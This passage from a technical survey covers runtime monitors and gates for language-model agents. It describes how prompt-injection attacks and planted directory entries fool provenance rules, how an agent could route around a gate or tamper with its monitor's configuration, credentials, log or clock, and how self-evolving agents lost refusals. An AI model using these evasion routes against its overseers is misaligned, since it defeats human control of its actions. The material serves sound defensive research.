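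All these inferences need a reliable model of the system, and an owner hardly ever has one when the system is a language model. The agent itself is also becoming a poorer source of clues. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make the most advanced models monitorable are weakening.

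### Events that have not arrived yet

When several agents work together, information about an event may not yet have reached the place where a decision is made. Ferrando avoids this problem by assuming a central event layer that delivers all events in order. Bollig (2026) does not make that assumption in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*.

The paper's example is a code review. One agent runs tests, another checks security, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge a change into the product. The tests pass, and the result reaches the committer. A later test then fails, but the message reporting the failure is still on its way when the committer decides. A monitor that reads one log sorted by sending time would find the failure and block the merge. The committer can't consult such a log because it has only the information it has received.

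Causal past logic therefore judges a rule on an event's causal past, meaning everything connected to the event by a chain of local steps and messages. Its main addition to ordinary past-time logic is an operator that moves to the latest known event of another agent and evaluates a formula there. The committer's rule then requires the following:

- The latest known events of the tester and the security checker both concern the version now proposed.
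- At the tester's latest known event, the tests have passed, with no failure or restart since.
- At the security checker's latest known event, the version has been cleared, with no critical finding or restart since.

To evaluate the formulas, each agent counts how many events of every other agent lie in its causal past. Every message carries the sender's counts and the current truth values of the formulas. The receiver copies an entry only if the sender's count is higher, so a late message can't overwrite newer information. Bollig proves that the value computed at each event equals the formula's meaning at that event, and checks the central argument in the proof assistant Lean.

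In the example, the rule correctly applies the formula and allows the merge, but the product now contains code that has failed a test. An owner who finds that unacceptable needs to change the procedure rather than the monitor. The committer could ask the tester for a final result, and the tester could refuse to start new tests until the merge is complete. The proof also covers only the messages that the framework handles. If two agents exchange information through a shared file, the counts will not include that exchange.

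It is easy to write such a rule so that it applies to the wrong agent's history. Bollig asked a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra to write a workflow whose rule depended on another agent's past test results. In one of three attempts, the coding agent put the temporal operator outside the remote operator, so the rule applied to the deciding agent's history instead of the tester's. The coding agent's own tests exposed the mistake, and all three final versions were correct.

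### Replaying recorded attacks

How much of the necessary information do existing records of language-model agents contain? Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined this by replaying published recordings through MonPoly, a monitor for rules written in MFOTL. They ran no agents, so the study measures whether a rule raises an alarm, not whether an attack would have been stopped. (Experiments with live agents raise further questions.)

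The recordings came mainly from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the emails and other data that an office agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks innocent but the chain ends in a harmful step. A program sorted the calls into classes by keywords in the tools' names and discarded any call that fitted no class. One STAC chain consists of a database search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. MonPoly received only "approval, destructive action" for this chain and raised no alarm. Nobody can tell from the tool's name whether a person gave that approval.

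All five rules have the same form as R1, in which a certain kind of action requires an earlier approval. The table shows how often each rule raised an alarm on AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The last column is the benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs on which a monitor raises an alarm.

| Kind of action | Typical keywords | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
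| Destructive | delete, cancel | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Financial | transfer, pay | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating or configuring something | set, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs. With so few harmless runs, the true rate of flags on harmless runs could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful final step in 347 chains (71.8%), but STAC has no harmless runs for comparison. Two other monitors, one formally verified and the other developed independently, flagged the same number, so the logic worked as intended and any weakness lies in the rules or the data.

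Kekatos and colleagues also replayed the 571 labelled agent records in R-Judge, and the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the harm in these records, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, depends on what a text means, so rules about the order of actions can't detect it.

The alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. When it came early, the median lead was one tool call. With a decision boundary in place, an alarm at the harmful call itself is still early enough. Some of the early alarms may have had nothing to do with the attack, because a rule that reacts to every outgoing email also reacts to the ones the user asked for.

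Keyword sorting also introduced errors. The approval keywords originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Removing a user from the messaging service Slack therefore counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in the run. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a related error after seeing the results; before the corrections, the rules flagged 61.6% of attacks and 31.7% of harmless runs. Depending on how they sorted the tools, the rules flagged 69.0% to 79.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and 26.0% to 43.9% of harmless runs.

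### Why the rules could only spot risky actions

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, so "approved" is always false and a rule of the form G(transfer → O approved) amounts to G ¬transfer, "no transfer ever takes place". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. The effect is clearest in the banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is a banking assistant's normal work.

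Better software could not recover the missing approvals. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task at the start, so the user cannot approve anything the agent later proposes. STAC has more conversation, and a strict search of the users' messages found language granting permission in 39 of the 483 chains. That language came before the harmful step in only three of them.

τ-bench, a collection of customer service tasks, provides a useful comparison because its agents must ask for confirmation before they change anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs, or 52.5%, the user gives explicit permission before the change. Agent records can thus contain approvals if the setting allows for them. Unfortunately, τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how well the five rules would separate good runs from bad ones.

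AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge have no timestamps, so a rule like R3 could not be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own logs. One of their rules lets an agent export data only if consent is less than 24 hours old. MonPoly correctly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one 48 hours after. This confirms that the logic can express such a rule, but not how often real agents break it.

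### A history that attackers can write

AgentDojo does contain some useful history. Suppose a banking assistant reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In an attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. A rule can tell the runs apart by checking where the account number came from, but not by checking actions alone, because both runs make the same calls.

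Kekatos and colleagues therefore narrowed the financial rule to transfers whose payee had never appeared in a sender or recipient field. The financial rule alone then raised false alarms on 24.0% of harmless banking runs, down from 44.0%, while its detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm percentages come from only 25 runs, but across all the recorded models the change removed false alarms from 75 of 700. The narrower rule could not have added any, so only the size of the reduction is informative. A similar rule for email recipients had a smaller effect.

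This improvement depends on text that an attacker may be able to write. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account, 94% of the banking alarms disappeared. For email recipients, the figure was 99%. The same information in ordinary prose had no effect, because the program recognised only structured entries. The planted line misled only the monitor, which treated it as history.

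The fix was to accept a payee as known only if the name came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made, because a planted line does not answer a lookup. With this change, none of the planted lines removed an alarm, and detection and benign firing did not change. Restricting the rule to tool results would not have solved the problem, since a planted line can arrive inside a tool result. The rule for email recipients already had that restriction.

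Kekatos and colleagues tested the repair against only one family of attacks. They note that it fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or take over the lookup tool. An attacker might get around the repair more easily by first sending the victim one cent. The rule treats past senders as known, so a genuine lookup would then return the attacker's account.

The weak and repaired versions gave identical results on recordings without planted lines, so an owner who tests a provenance rule only on ordinary runs cannot tell whether it is safe to rely on.

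### What each event should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. The table groups them by what a rule could use them for.

| Fields | Possible use |
|---|---|
| tool, action | Distinguish a change from a lookup |
| object, recipient | Match an approval to its update, or a payment to its payee |
| approval_id | Link a change to the approval of that change, as R1 requires |
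| timestamp | Check deadlines such as R3's |
| session_id | Keep the history of one session apart from another's |
| state_before, state_after | Establish what an action actually changed |
| actor, source | Identify who acted and where information came from |
| trust_domain | Separate trusted data from text an outsider may have written |

The attack collections record tools and actions, and some objects and recipients. They lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the two state fields and the trust domain. According to Kekatos and colleagues, the software that runs an agent has access to all twelve fields whenever it calls a tool, so recording them should take little extra work.

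The list has no field that shows whether an event is a request or a completed effect. The two state fields would often show the difference, but an explicit mark would be safer. An approval field also stays empty if the agent never pauses for approval of its proposal. So for R1, the owner has to build that pause into the agent's work before a monitor can check it.

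## Do the guarantees survive changes to the system, the agent or the monitor?

Suppose the supplier replaces the operations agent's language model after deployment. The pre-deployment tests covered only the old model, so they are now out of date. The monitor's verdicts are still valid, because an LTL3 verdict already allows for every continuation of the trace, including anything the new model might do. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) notes that runtime verification deals only with observed executions and therefore works on black-box systems.

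Ferrando's prevention guarantee is just as independent of the agent. If the new model is more reckless than the old one, the gate for R1 will refuse more requests, but it still won't let an unapproved change through. (The owner does lose the statistics gathered on the old model, which is a separate problem.)

This independence matters because some agents change even when no supplier updates them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that alter their own model, memory, tools or workflow. One coding agent kept notes on what it learned from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had attacked the agent or retrained its model. An owner who had approved it because it refused harmful requests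 would have been relying on behaviour that it no longer showed in nearly half of cases. A gate that requires approval before each production change does not rely on the agent's refusals, though it does not stop harmful code that no rule covers.

### Five premises

The guarantees depend on the software around the agent, which the agent can alter through its work. The table lists five changes that matter.

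| Change | Premise that fails | What the monitor reports | How the owner could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool or service acts outside the decision boundary | Every effect passes through the gate | Nothing unusual | Compare the live system with the log |
| An event comes to mean something else | Events match what happened | Verdicts that may be wrong | Test the effect independently |
| The requirement changes but the rule does not | The rule expresses the requirement | Correct verdicts on an outdated rule | Review the rule |
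| The system departs from the model behind a predictive monitor or shield | The model allows every real run | Verdicts that may be wrong | Watch for events that contradict the model |
| Somebody alters the monitor, its credentials or its log | The monitor is the one the owner approved | Nothing, or whatever the altered monitor produces | Check the monitor from outside |

### A service that the gate does not cover

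Suppose the agent builds a small maintenance service that installs updates on many servers at once. The service is a sensible addition, and a reviewer approves it as update 19. The gate intercepts the agent's own installation commands, but not those the service runs with its own credentials.

| Time | What happens | Event the monitor receives | Verdict on full R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | A reviewer approves update 19, the new service | approval of update 19 | inconclusive |
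| 11:05 | The agent installs update 19 | installation of update 19 | inconclusive |
| 11:30 | The agent asks the service to install update 20 | none | inconclusive |
| 11:31 | The service installs update 20, which nobody has approved | none | inconclusive |

The run breaks R1 at 11:31, but the monitor's record is the same as if the service had stayed idle. Before 11:05 the record was sufficient, because every installation had to go through the gate. The deployment made installations outside the gate possible, so the record is no longer sufficient.

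The owner can close the gap by gating deployment with its own rule, R5: G(deploy(*s*) → O guarded(*s*)), for every service *s*. The event "guarded" means that a trusted component has confirmed that the service can reach production only through the gate. The system that issues credentials is a good source for this event, because it can give the new service only an account whose requests all go to the gate.

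With R5 in force, at 11:05 the gate holds the deployment until the credential system has set up that account, and the service then starts. When the service's request to install update 20 reaches the gate at 11:31, the gate finds no approval and blocks the request.

An induction similar to Ferrando's shows why this works. At the start, every route to production passes through the gate. A new route can appear only through an action such as a deployment, a new credential or an opened network port. If the gate checks all these actions and blocks any that would create an unguarded route, no unguarded route can ever appear. The argument fails if the owner's list of actions that can create routes is incomplete, or if an administrator creates a route by hand. The owner should therefore also compare the installed versions with the log every night, which would reveal update 20, though perhaps half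 a day late.

R5 concerns what the service can reach, which is much easier to predict than what its code will do. L3M, a runtime that Amazon researchers wrote in the proof assistant Lean, applies the same idea to tools that agents write for themselves (Eisenach, George and colleagues, *L3M*, 2026). When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access in the agent's grant, and every operation on files, processes or the network requires a token. A program's type lists the tokens it needs, so a person can see what the program may access without reading its code. Even if an attacker plants an instruction that changes the model's requests, the agent still has only the access in its grant.

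Eisenach and colleagues prove that a program L3M admits as a tool uses only operations from an approved set, and that a new agent's grant never exceeds that of the agent that created it. They also list what the proofs don't cover. For example, the first proof covers only the operations a program names directly, and the build process, not a proof, prevents programs from forging tokens. A service that the agent installs on another server would run outside L3M, so its credentials would have to limit it there.

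Owners should not rely on the agent to vet new tools. Shao and colleagues found that agents built on leading models of the time created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. The agents also failed to identify and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time.

### Events and rules that go out of date

A system change can alter what an event means without changing its name. Suppose a database supplier changes its software so that revoking access blocks new logins but no longer ends open sessions. The agent opens a session at 09:02, and an administrator revokes its access at 09:40. The monitor for R3 records a revocation well within the hour, but at noon the agent is still reading customer data. The trace looks the same as one recorded before the supplier's change. The owner can avoid this by checking that each revocation has worked before reporting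 it to the monitor. A trusted program tries a query through the old session, and the monitor receives "revoke" only when the query fails.

Approvals can drift in the same way if "update 17" is only a name and somebody changes the file it refers to. L3M has a good solution for build scripts. An agent may edit a script, but only a human can approve it. The approval is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact text the human read, so any later edit changes the hash and cancels the approval. R1's approvals could work the same way.

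Drift that makes a gate too strict is easier to notice than drift that makes it too lenient, because people complain only when the gate refuses legitimate actions. In Ferrando's experiment, an approval counted as recent for six steps, and each completed tool call added a step. If engineers gave that agent a new diagnostic tool that it used constantly, approvals would expire sooner and the gate would refuse legitimate repairs.

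A rule can go out of date even if every event keeps its meaning. Suppose the company starts controlling its website's features with switches in a settings database. The agent can now change what customers see without installing anything. R1 covers installations, so its monitor correctly reports no violation, but R1 no longer ensures that a second person agrees to each change customers will notice. No monitor for R1 can detect this, because the trace doesn't contain the owner's intentions.

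*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proposes that developers check for this problem at each release by asking whether the original safety rules still hold without modification and whether the new capability needs a guarantee that none of those rules provides. The paper follows one runtime through a long series of releases, ending with a version that modifies itself in a controlled way. This shows that a team can keep up the practice, but it doesn't measure how often the check would miss a gap like the settings database.

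### Verdicts that depend on a model

Without knowledge of the system, a monitor can never reach a verdict on R2, which requires a revocation sometime after every grant. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) studies what changes when the monitor has such knowledge, and defines an assumption as the set of traces the monitor may encounter. The verdicts work as in LTL3, except that only continuations within the assumption count.

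One of their examples, about requests and acknowledgements, also applies to the short form of R2. Suppose the service that revokes privileges has a known fault. If it grants a second privilege while the first is outstanding, it hangs and never revokes anything again. Under this assumption, two grants in a row are enough for the verdict "violated", and R2 becomes monitorable.

However, the verdict now depends on the fault. If the supplier repairs it in June and nobody updates the monitor, the monitor will still report "violated" after two grants in a row, although the revocations may arrive a few minutes later. An outdated assumption can also produce a false "satisfied". In one of Bollig's example systems, either an error or a particular harmless event will occur, but never both. A monitor that observes the harmless event therefore reports that no error will ever occur. The owner might then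 switch the monitor off and miss an error that a later version of the system makes possible.

Knowing more about the system doesn't always let the monitor reach more verdicts. "R2 and R4" is monitorable in the ordinary sense only because the agent could always violate it by editing the monitor's configuration. If the owner assumes that such edits are impossible, only R2 is left, and no verdict is reachable. Henzinger and Saraç give a similar example, but also prove that a safety property remains a safety property under any stronger assumption. R1, R3 and R4 are safety properties, so they stay monitorable whatever the owner learns about the system.

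During a gradual upgrade, a monitor may be unable to reach a verdict because it doesn't know which version of a service is running. Suppose every privilege must eventually end, and that after a restart the old revocation service never revokes anything again, while the new one is guaranteed to end every privilege. If a privilege is outstanding at a restart, the rule is violated under the old assumption and satisfied under the new one, so the monitor can't give either verdict. Henzinger and Saraç prove that a rule that is monitorable under each of two assumptions stays monitorable when either might hold, provided that the two never lead to opposite verdicts.

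### Monitoring the assumptions

Assumptions therefore need monitoring too. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) describes monitors that also check whether the trace follows the assumptions. Besides "satisfied", "violated" and "inconclusive", these monitors can return a fourth verdict, "out of model", when no run the model allows fits the observations. After the June repair, two grants in a row would still cause a false alarm. But at the next revocation the verdict would change to "out of model", and the owner would know that the assumption was wrong.

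This works only if an event can show that the assumption is false. Suppose the owner assumes that the service eventually revokes every privilege. The verdict on R2 is then "satisfied" before the first event, and no finite trace can show that the assumption is false. Henzinger and Saraç show how to construct, for any rule, an assumption under which the rule becomes a safety property. For R2, the construction yields the assumption that R2 holds, which is useless. Owners should therefore state their assumptions as safety properties wherever they can. For example, a monitor can catch every breach of the assumption that the service revokes every privilege within 60 minutes.

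The method also includes a reset that preserves history. After a final verdict, a monitor has nothing more to report, even once the owner has dealt with the problem. An ordinary restart would erase its history. Suppose a rule forbids the agent to use an emergency password, and the monitor is built on the assumption that the password works only once. The agent uses it, the monitor reports a violation, and the owner investigates and resets the monitor. The new verdict is "satisfied", because the monitor still has the first use on record and the assumption rules out a second. A restarted monitor would return "inconclusive". If the agent uses the password again, the reset monitor's verdict becomes "out of model", and the owner learns that the password works more than once.

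*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends assumption-based monitoring to rules with deadlines and to observations with uncertain times or data. In its experiments, assumptions let the monitor reach verdicts earlier and check rules about events it could not observe.

A shield depends on its model in the same way. The shield for website updates assumed that at most one other server could crash during an update, which stops being true if the agent later moves two of the servers onto one physical machine. A monitor would detect the error only when both servers crashed, which might be during an update. A better safeguard would be to check the move before it happens, against a rule that no two of the servers may share a machine.

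Some monitors learn a statistical model of the agent from its past runs and raise an alarm when the predicted risk gets too high. They can warn earlier than a monitor that waits for a bad prefix. But their predictions depend on how the agent behaved in those runs, so replacing its language model would make them unreliable even if nothing else changed.

### Protecting the monitor

Computer security experts have had a standard for this kind of mechanism since the early 1970s. A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may do. It must meet three requirements:

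- The system always invokes it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

R4 is meant to meet the second requirement by forbidding the agent from editing the monitor's configuration, but all three show where it falls short.

The agent can edit a configuration file directly, but it might also restore an old copy from a backup, deploy an earlier version of the monitor, or delete the machine that runs the monitor. "Always invoked" means the gate covers all these routes. If the owner exempts a program, such as the backup software, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must also meet the other two requirements.

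The formula for R4 also covers only the configuration. Without changing that file, an agent could delete the account the monitor uses to read the log, forge approvals with a reviewer's key, or set the clock back to postpone R3's deadline. The owner has to protect the monitor's program, credentials, log and clock, as well as the source of the approvals. Separate accounts can help, as file permissions do for the configuration. R4 is still useful as an alarm, because the owner should know about attempts to edit the monitor even when they fail.

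The third requirement is easy to meet for the rules but hard for the rest of the mechanism. The monitor for R1 has three states for each update, so an engineer can check them all. The mechanism also includes the software that turns shell commands into events, which is much larger than the monitor. A language model that judges whether actions are safe fails this requirement, because nobody can test it completely.

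*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep the monitor where the agent can't modify it. It considers programs that can rewrite all of their own source code. For any part of the source that encodes a safety rule, some sequence of rewrites changes that part. An internal checker can be rewritten too, because its code is in the same source. The result follows fairly directly from the assumption that the program can rewrite everything, and it doesn't show how likely such rewrites are. But it does mean that a safety rule for such a program can be guaranteed unconditionally only if it is enforced somewhere the program can't write.

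Recent designs for self-modifying agents follow this principle. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent revises its own operating instructions, but a revision becomes permanent only after it passes a check that includes earlier cases. The design assumes that the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of accepted revisions. L3M builds such restrictions into the runtime. Only the runtime writes an agent's log, the agent cannot write to the location where its grant is stored, and a proof shows that no agent can issue a grant to itself.

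If an agent crashes the monitor and the gate fails closed, the tampering is easy to notice because all changes to production stop. Loosening a rule or deleting a log entry causes no such disruption. To detect a loosened rule, a separate program could every hour request a harmless change that lacks approval, and raise an alarm unless the gate refuses it. An attacker could make the altered monitor refuse only these test requests, so the owner should also compare the monitor's program and rules with copies the agent can't reach.

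### Replacing a rule while the agent runs

Owners also have good reasons to change a monitor. Suppose the owner shortens R3's limit from 60 minutes to 30 at 09:40, while the agent still has the database access it received at 09:02. The simplest method is to stop the old monitor and start a new one, but the new monitor has no record of the grant, so it will never report that access, however long the agent keeps it. If the owner instead applies the new limit to the old grant, the deadline becomes 09:32, and the monitor reports a violation at once, although the agent had broken no rule in force at the time. A reasonable compromise is to let outstanding privileges last until 30 minutes after the change or their old deadline, whichever comes first, which here is 10:02. The logic doesn't determine how to treat existing grants, so the owner has to decide before the switch.

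*Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in systems that adjust themselves during operation. Its main example is a set of medical sensors worn by a patient. When a central unit requests data, the thermometer must answer within two seconds and the pulse sensor within two seconds after that. If the patient's condition worsens, doctors may add a sensor in the middle of this exchange. A restarted monitor would then wait for readings the existing sensors had already sent.

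Carwehl and colleagues represent each rule as an automaton and change the automaton while it is idle, without losing its current position. They provide templates for common changes, so an engineer doesn't have to redesign the automaton by hand. In their evaluation, which included a prototype of the sensor network, changing the automaton this way was over five times faster than redeploying and restarting the monitors. A person still decides which requirements have changed and how.

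A monitor stores only what its current rule needs, so keeping its position is not always enough when the rule changes. Suppose the owner changes R1 to require approval from two reviewers. The old monitor has recorded that somebody approved update 21, but not who or how many. The new monitor has to read the old log from the beginning, which works only if the log includes the reviewers' names. Owners should keep the full log for longer than their present rules require. They also have to state that the new rule applies only to changes made after the switch, or the new monitor will report every earlier installation that had a single approval.

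Sometimes the rule stays the same and only the program that checks it changes. Ferrando proves that the gate's decisions stay the same if the new program always gives the gate the same response as the old one. The response includes the verdict, whether it arrived on time and its priority, so a program that returns the correct verdicts a second too late is not equivalent.

Tests of a replacement monitor need to include cases where time limits expire. Ferrando compared a temporal monitor with an independently written program on all 1,554 possible traces of up to four events, drawn from six kinds of event. All 5,910 verdicts agreed. But the rule included a limit of six steps, which can't expire in a trace of four events, so Ferrando tested 35 further cases with older approvals and checkpoints. Similarly, an owner who compares two monitors for R3 on a morning when the agent gives up every privilege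 within ten minutes has not tested the deadline.

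## How well do temporal monitors work on language-model agents?

Replaying old logs, as Kekatos and colleagues did, can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal or whether it would still have finished its task. That requires running agents with a monitor attached, which several groups have now done.

Their results need careful reading because proofs and measurements can look alike in a table. A proof that an agent never breaks a formula covers every run that meets the proof's assumptions, but it doesn't show that following the formula prevents the harmful outcomes the owner cares about. Experiments can measure a fall in those outcomes, but only in the runs tested.

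### Checking each call against the rules

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, has perhaps the simplest rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For R1, which forbids production changes without an earlier approval, the trigger would be a request to change production, the condition that no approval is on record, and the response to refuse. AgentSpec checks the rule when the agent proposes a tool call.

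In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that such rules can't refer to the state of the systems behind the tools, and that there is no proof the rules are enforced correctly. Their system, Agent-C, has predicates such as Before and After, which compare the data in different calls. R1 becomes "before any call that installs update *c*, there was a call that approved update *d*, and *c* = *d*". A rule can also include a database query, for instance to confirm that an order belongs to the customer asking about it.

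Agent-C intervenes while the language model is still producing its call.

1. The model writes a tool call, and Agent-C adds it provisionally to the trace.
2. Agent-C translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, determines whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another.
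5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error message in place of a call.

Step 3 tests for a bad prefix, except that Agent-C considers only finite continuations. Kamath and colleagues prove that no call that passes this test makes the rules impossible to satisfy, and that every run that ends normally satisfies them. The second result excludes runs that end in an error because the model stopped before making a required follow-up call. Both results assume that nothing else changes the database between the check and the call, so the time-of-check problem applies here too.

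The tests used τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Kamath and colleagues added 17 scenarios for each domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. The table gives the retail results for an open model and a commercial one. DynaGuard is a language model that checks whether each call follows the written policy.

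| Agent | Guard | Ordinary runs that kept the rules | Ordinary tasks completed within the rules | Adversarial runs that did the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

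AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on one measure, completing 38.7% of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C. But Kamath and colleagues, who developed Agent-C, wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the results may understate AgentSpec's performance. Task completion is also the least certain part of the Agent-C results. The conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* gives figures for the commercial models that are about six points lower, both with and without the guard, though Agent-C still improves completion by about three points.

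### Keeping the rules and avoiding harm

Agent-C discards every call that would break a rule, so all its runs must comply. The 100% in the table therefore mainly confirms that the software does what the proof describes. The other two columns are more informative.

The 0% harm result is encouraging, but it comes from 17 scenarios per domain, and in each one the policy already prohibited the harmful goal. The scenarios therefore show that Agent-C stops harm its rules describe, but they don't test harm that nobody wrote a rule against, which was the problem with the false homicide tip.

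An agent can also break a rule without doing the harm a user wants. In the adversarial retail runs, the unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the rules in 23.5% of runs and completed the harmful goal in 29.4%. In the remaining 47%, it broke at least one rule but did not complete the harmful goal.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) report a more extreme case in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. They checked recorded customer-service runs against 37 policy rules and counted the tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% in all three domains, but nearly all of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, its scores rose to 59%, 26% and 19%. If an owner had enforced all 37 rules equally, most of the monitor's alarms would have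 been about this procedural rule.

### Whether the agent still finishes its task

Figures for how many unsafe actions a monitor blocks are of little use without figures for how many tasks the agent completes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes one study on τ-bench in which guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this loss the "verifier tax" and note that nobody has replicated the finding.

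Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, almost entirely avoided this drawback. Its rules are contracts, written in LTL for finite traces, that pair an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid refund limits and guarantee that the agent never exceeds them. If the service fails, the monitor can attribute the problem to the service rather than the agent. Before each call, ContrAgent evaluates a fixed list of facts, such as which tool the agent is calling, with what arguments and how often, and blocks the call if it would permanently violate a contract. The agent then receives the contract's name, a short explanation and, where possible, the call it should make first.

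The live test used SOPBench, a collection of customer-service tasks with written operating procedures. Some requests are permitted and others forbidden, so an agent can fail by carrying out a forbidden request or by failing to carry out a permitted one. The table shows averages over seven domains for agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
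|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompted agent did worst on long procedures, completing only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent correctly handled only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent stayed at 98% because its verdicts don't depend on the model, but its completion rate fell to 68%.

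Xiao and colleagues also ran the same contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models and caught about 75%. The 98% is therefore not the share of all violations that the contracts cover. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the key action had succeeded raised the 75% by only 0.3 percentage points, so they attribute the remaining misses to missing rules. For Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, the contracts caught 55% of 95 recorded violations.

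### Telling the agent what to do next

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *MENTOR* that guards often spoil tasks because they only refuse calls. In their tests, agents under other guards kept making the same blocked call. Like a shield, MENTOR builds a game between the agent and its environment. It then marks whether each available call is safe and whether it brings an outstanding duty closer to completion.

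In MENTOR's example, a company travel manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests the distance check. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished before the trip is booked. A solver checks the arguments of each call. For instance, business class requires an urgent reason, and agents running without MENTOR often invented one. MENTOR takes the reason from the traveller's original request instead of relying on the agent's claim.

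Anand and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it in all five attempts. With MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate on retail tasks rose only from 23% to 26%. The largest gain was on a healthcare procedure, where Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 85%. These measured gains are not guarantees, partly because MENTOR relies on a language model to interpret free text in requests and tool results.

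*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested a gentler intervention. Its rules use LTL with variables for data such as file names, and the system checks each proposed call against the rules that a partial trace can already violate. The first time a call breaks a rule, the system blocks it and warns the agent. If the agent repeats exactly the same call, the system allows it. This can't guarantee that the agent keeps any rule, but it does show how readily agents accept correction, and in the tests they seldom repeated a blocked call.

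The test covered twelve kinds of workflow, with artificial arithmetic tools and 360 runs per model in each setting. Elkoussy and Perez scored each run by giving every rule a weight:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of violated rules ÷ total weight of all rules).

Blocking with a warning improved average compliance for five of seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and Gemma-4-31B from 0.79 to 0.96. The two models with the best unaided scores got slightly worse. A stricter version ended the run after three violations of the same rule, which prevented the agent from recovering. Three models scored lower with this version than with no intervention.

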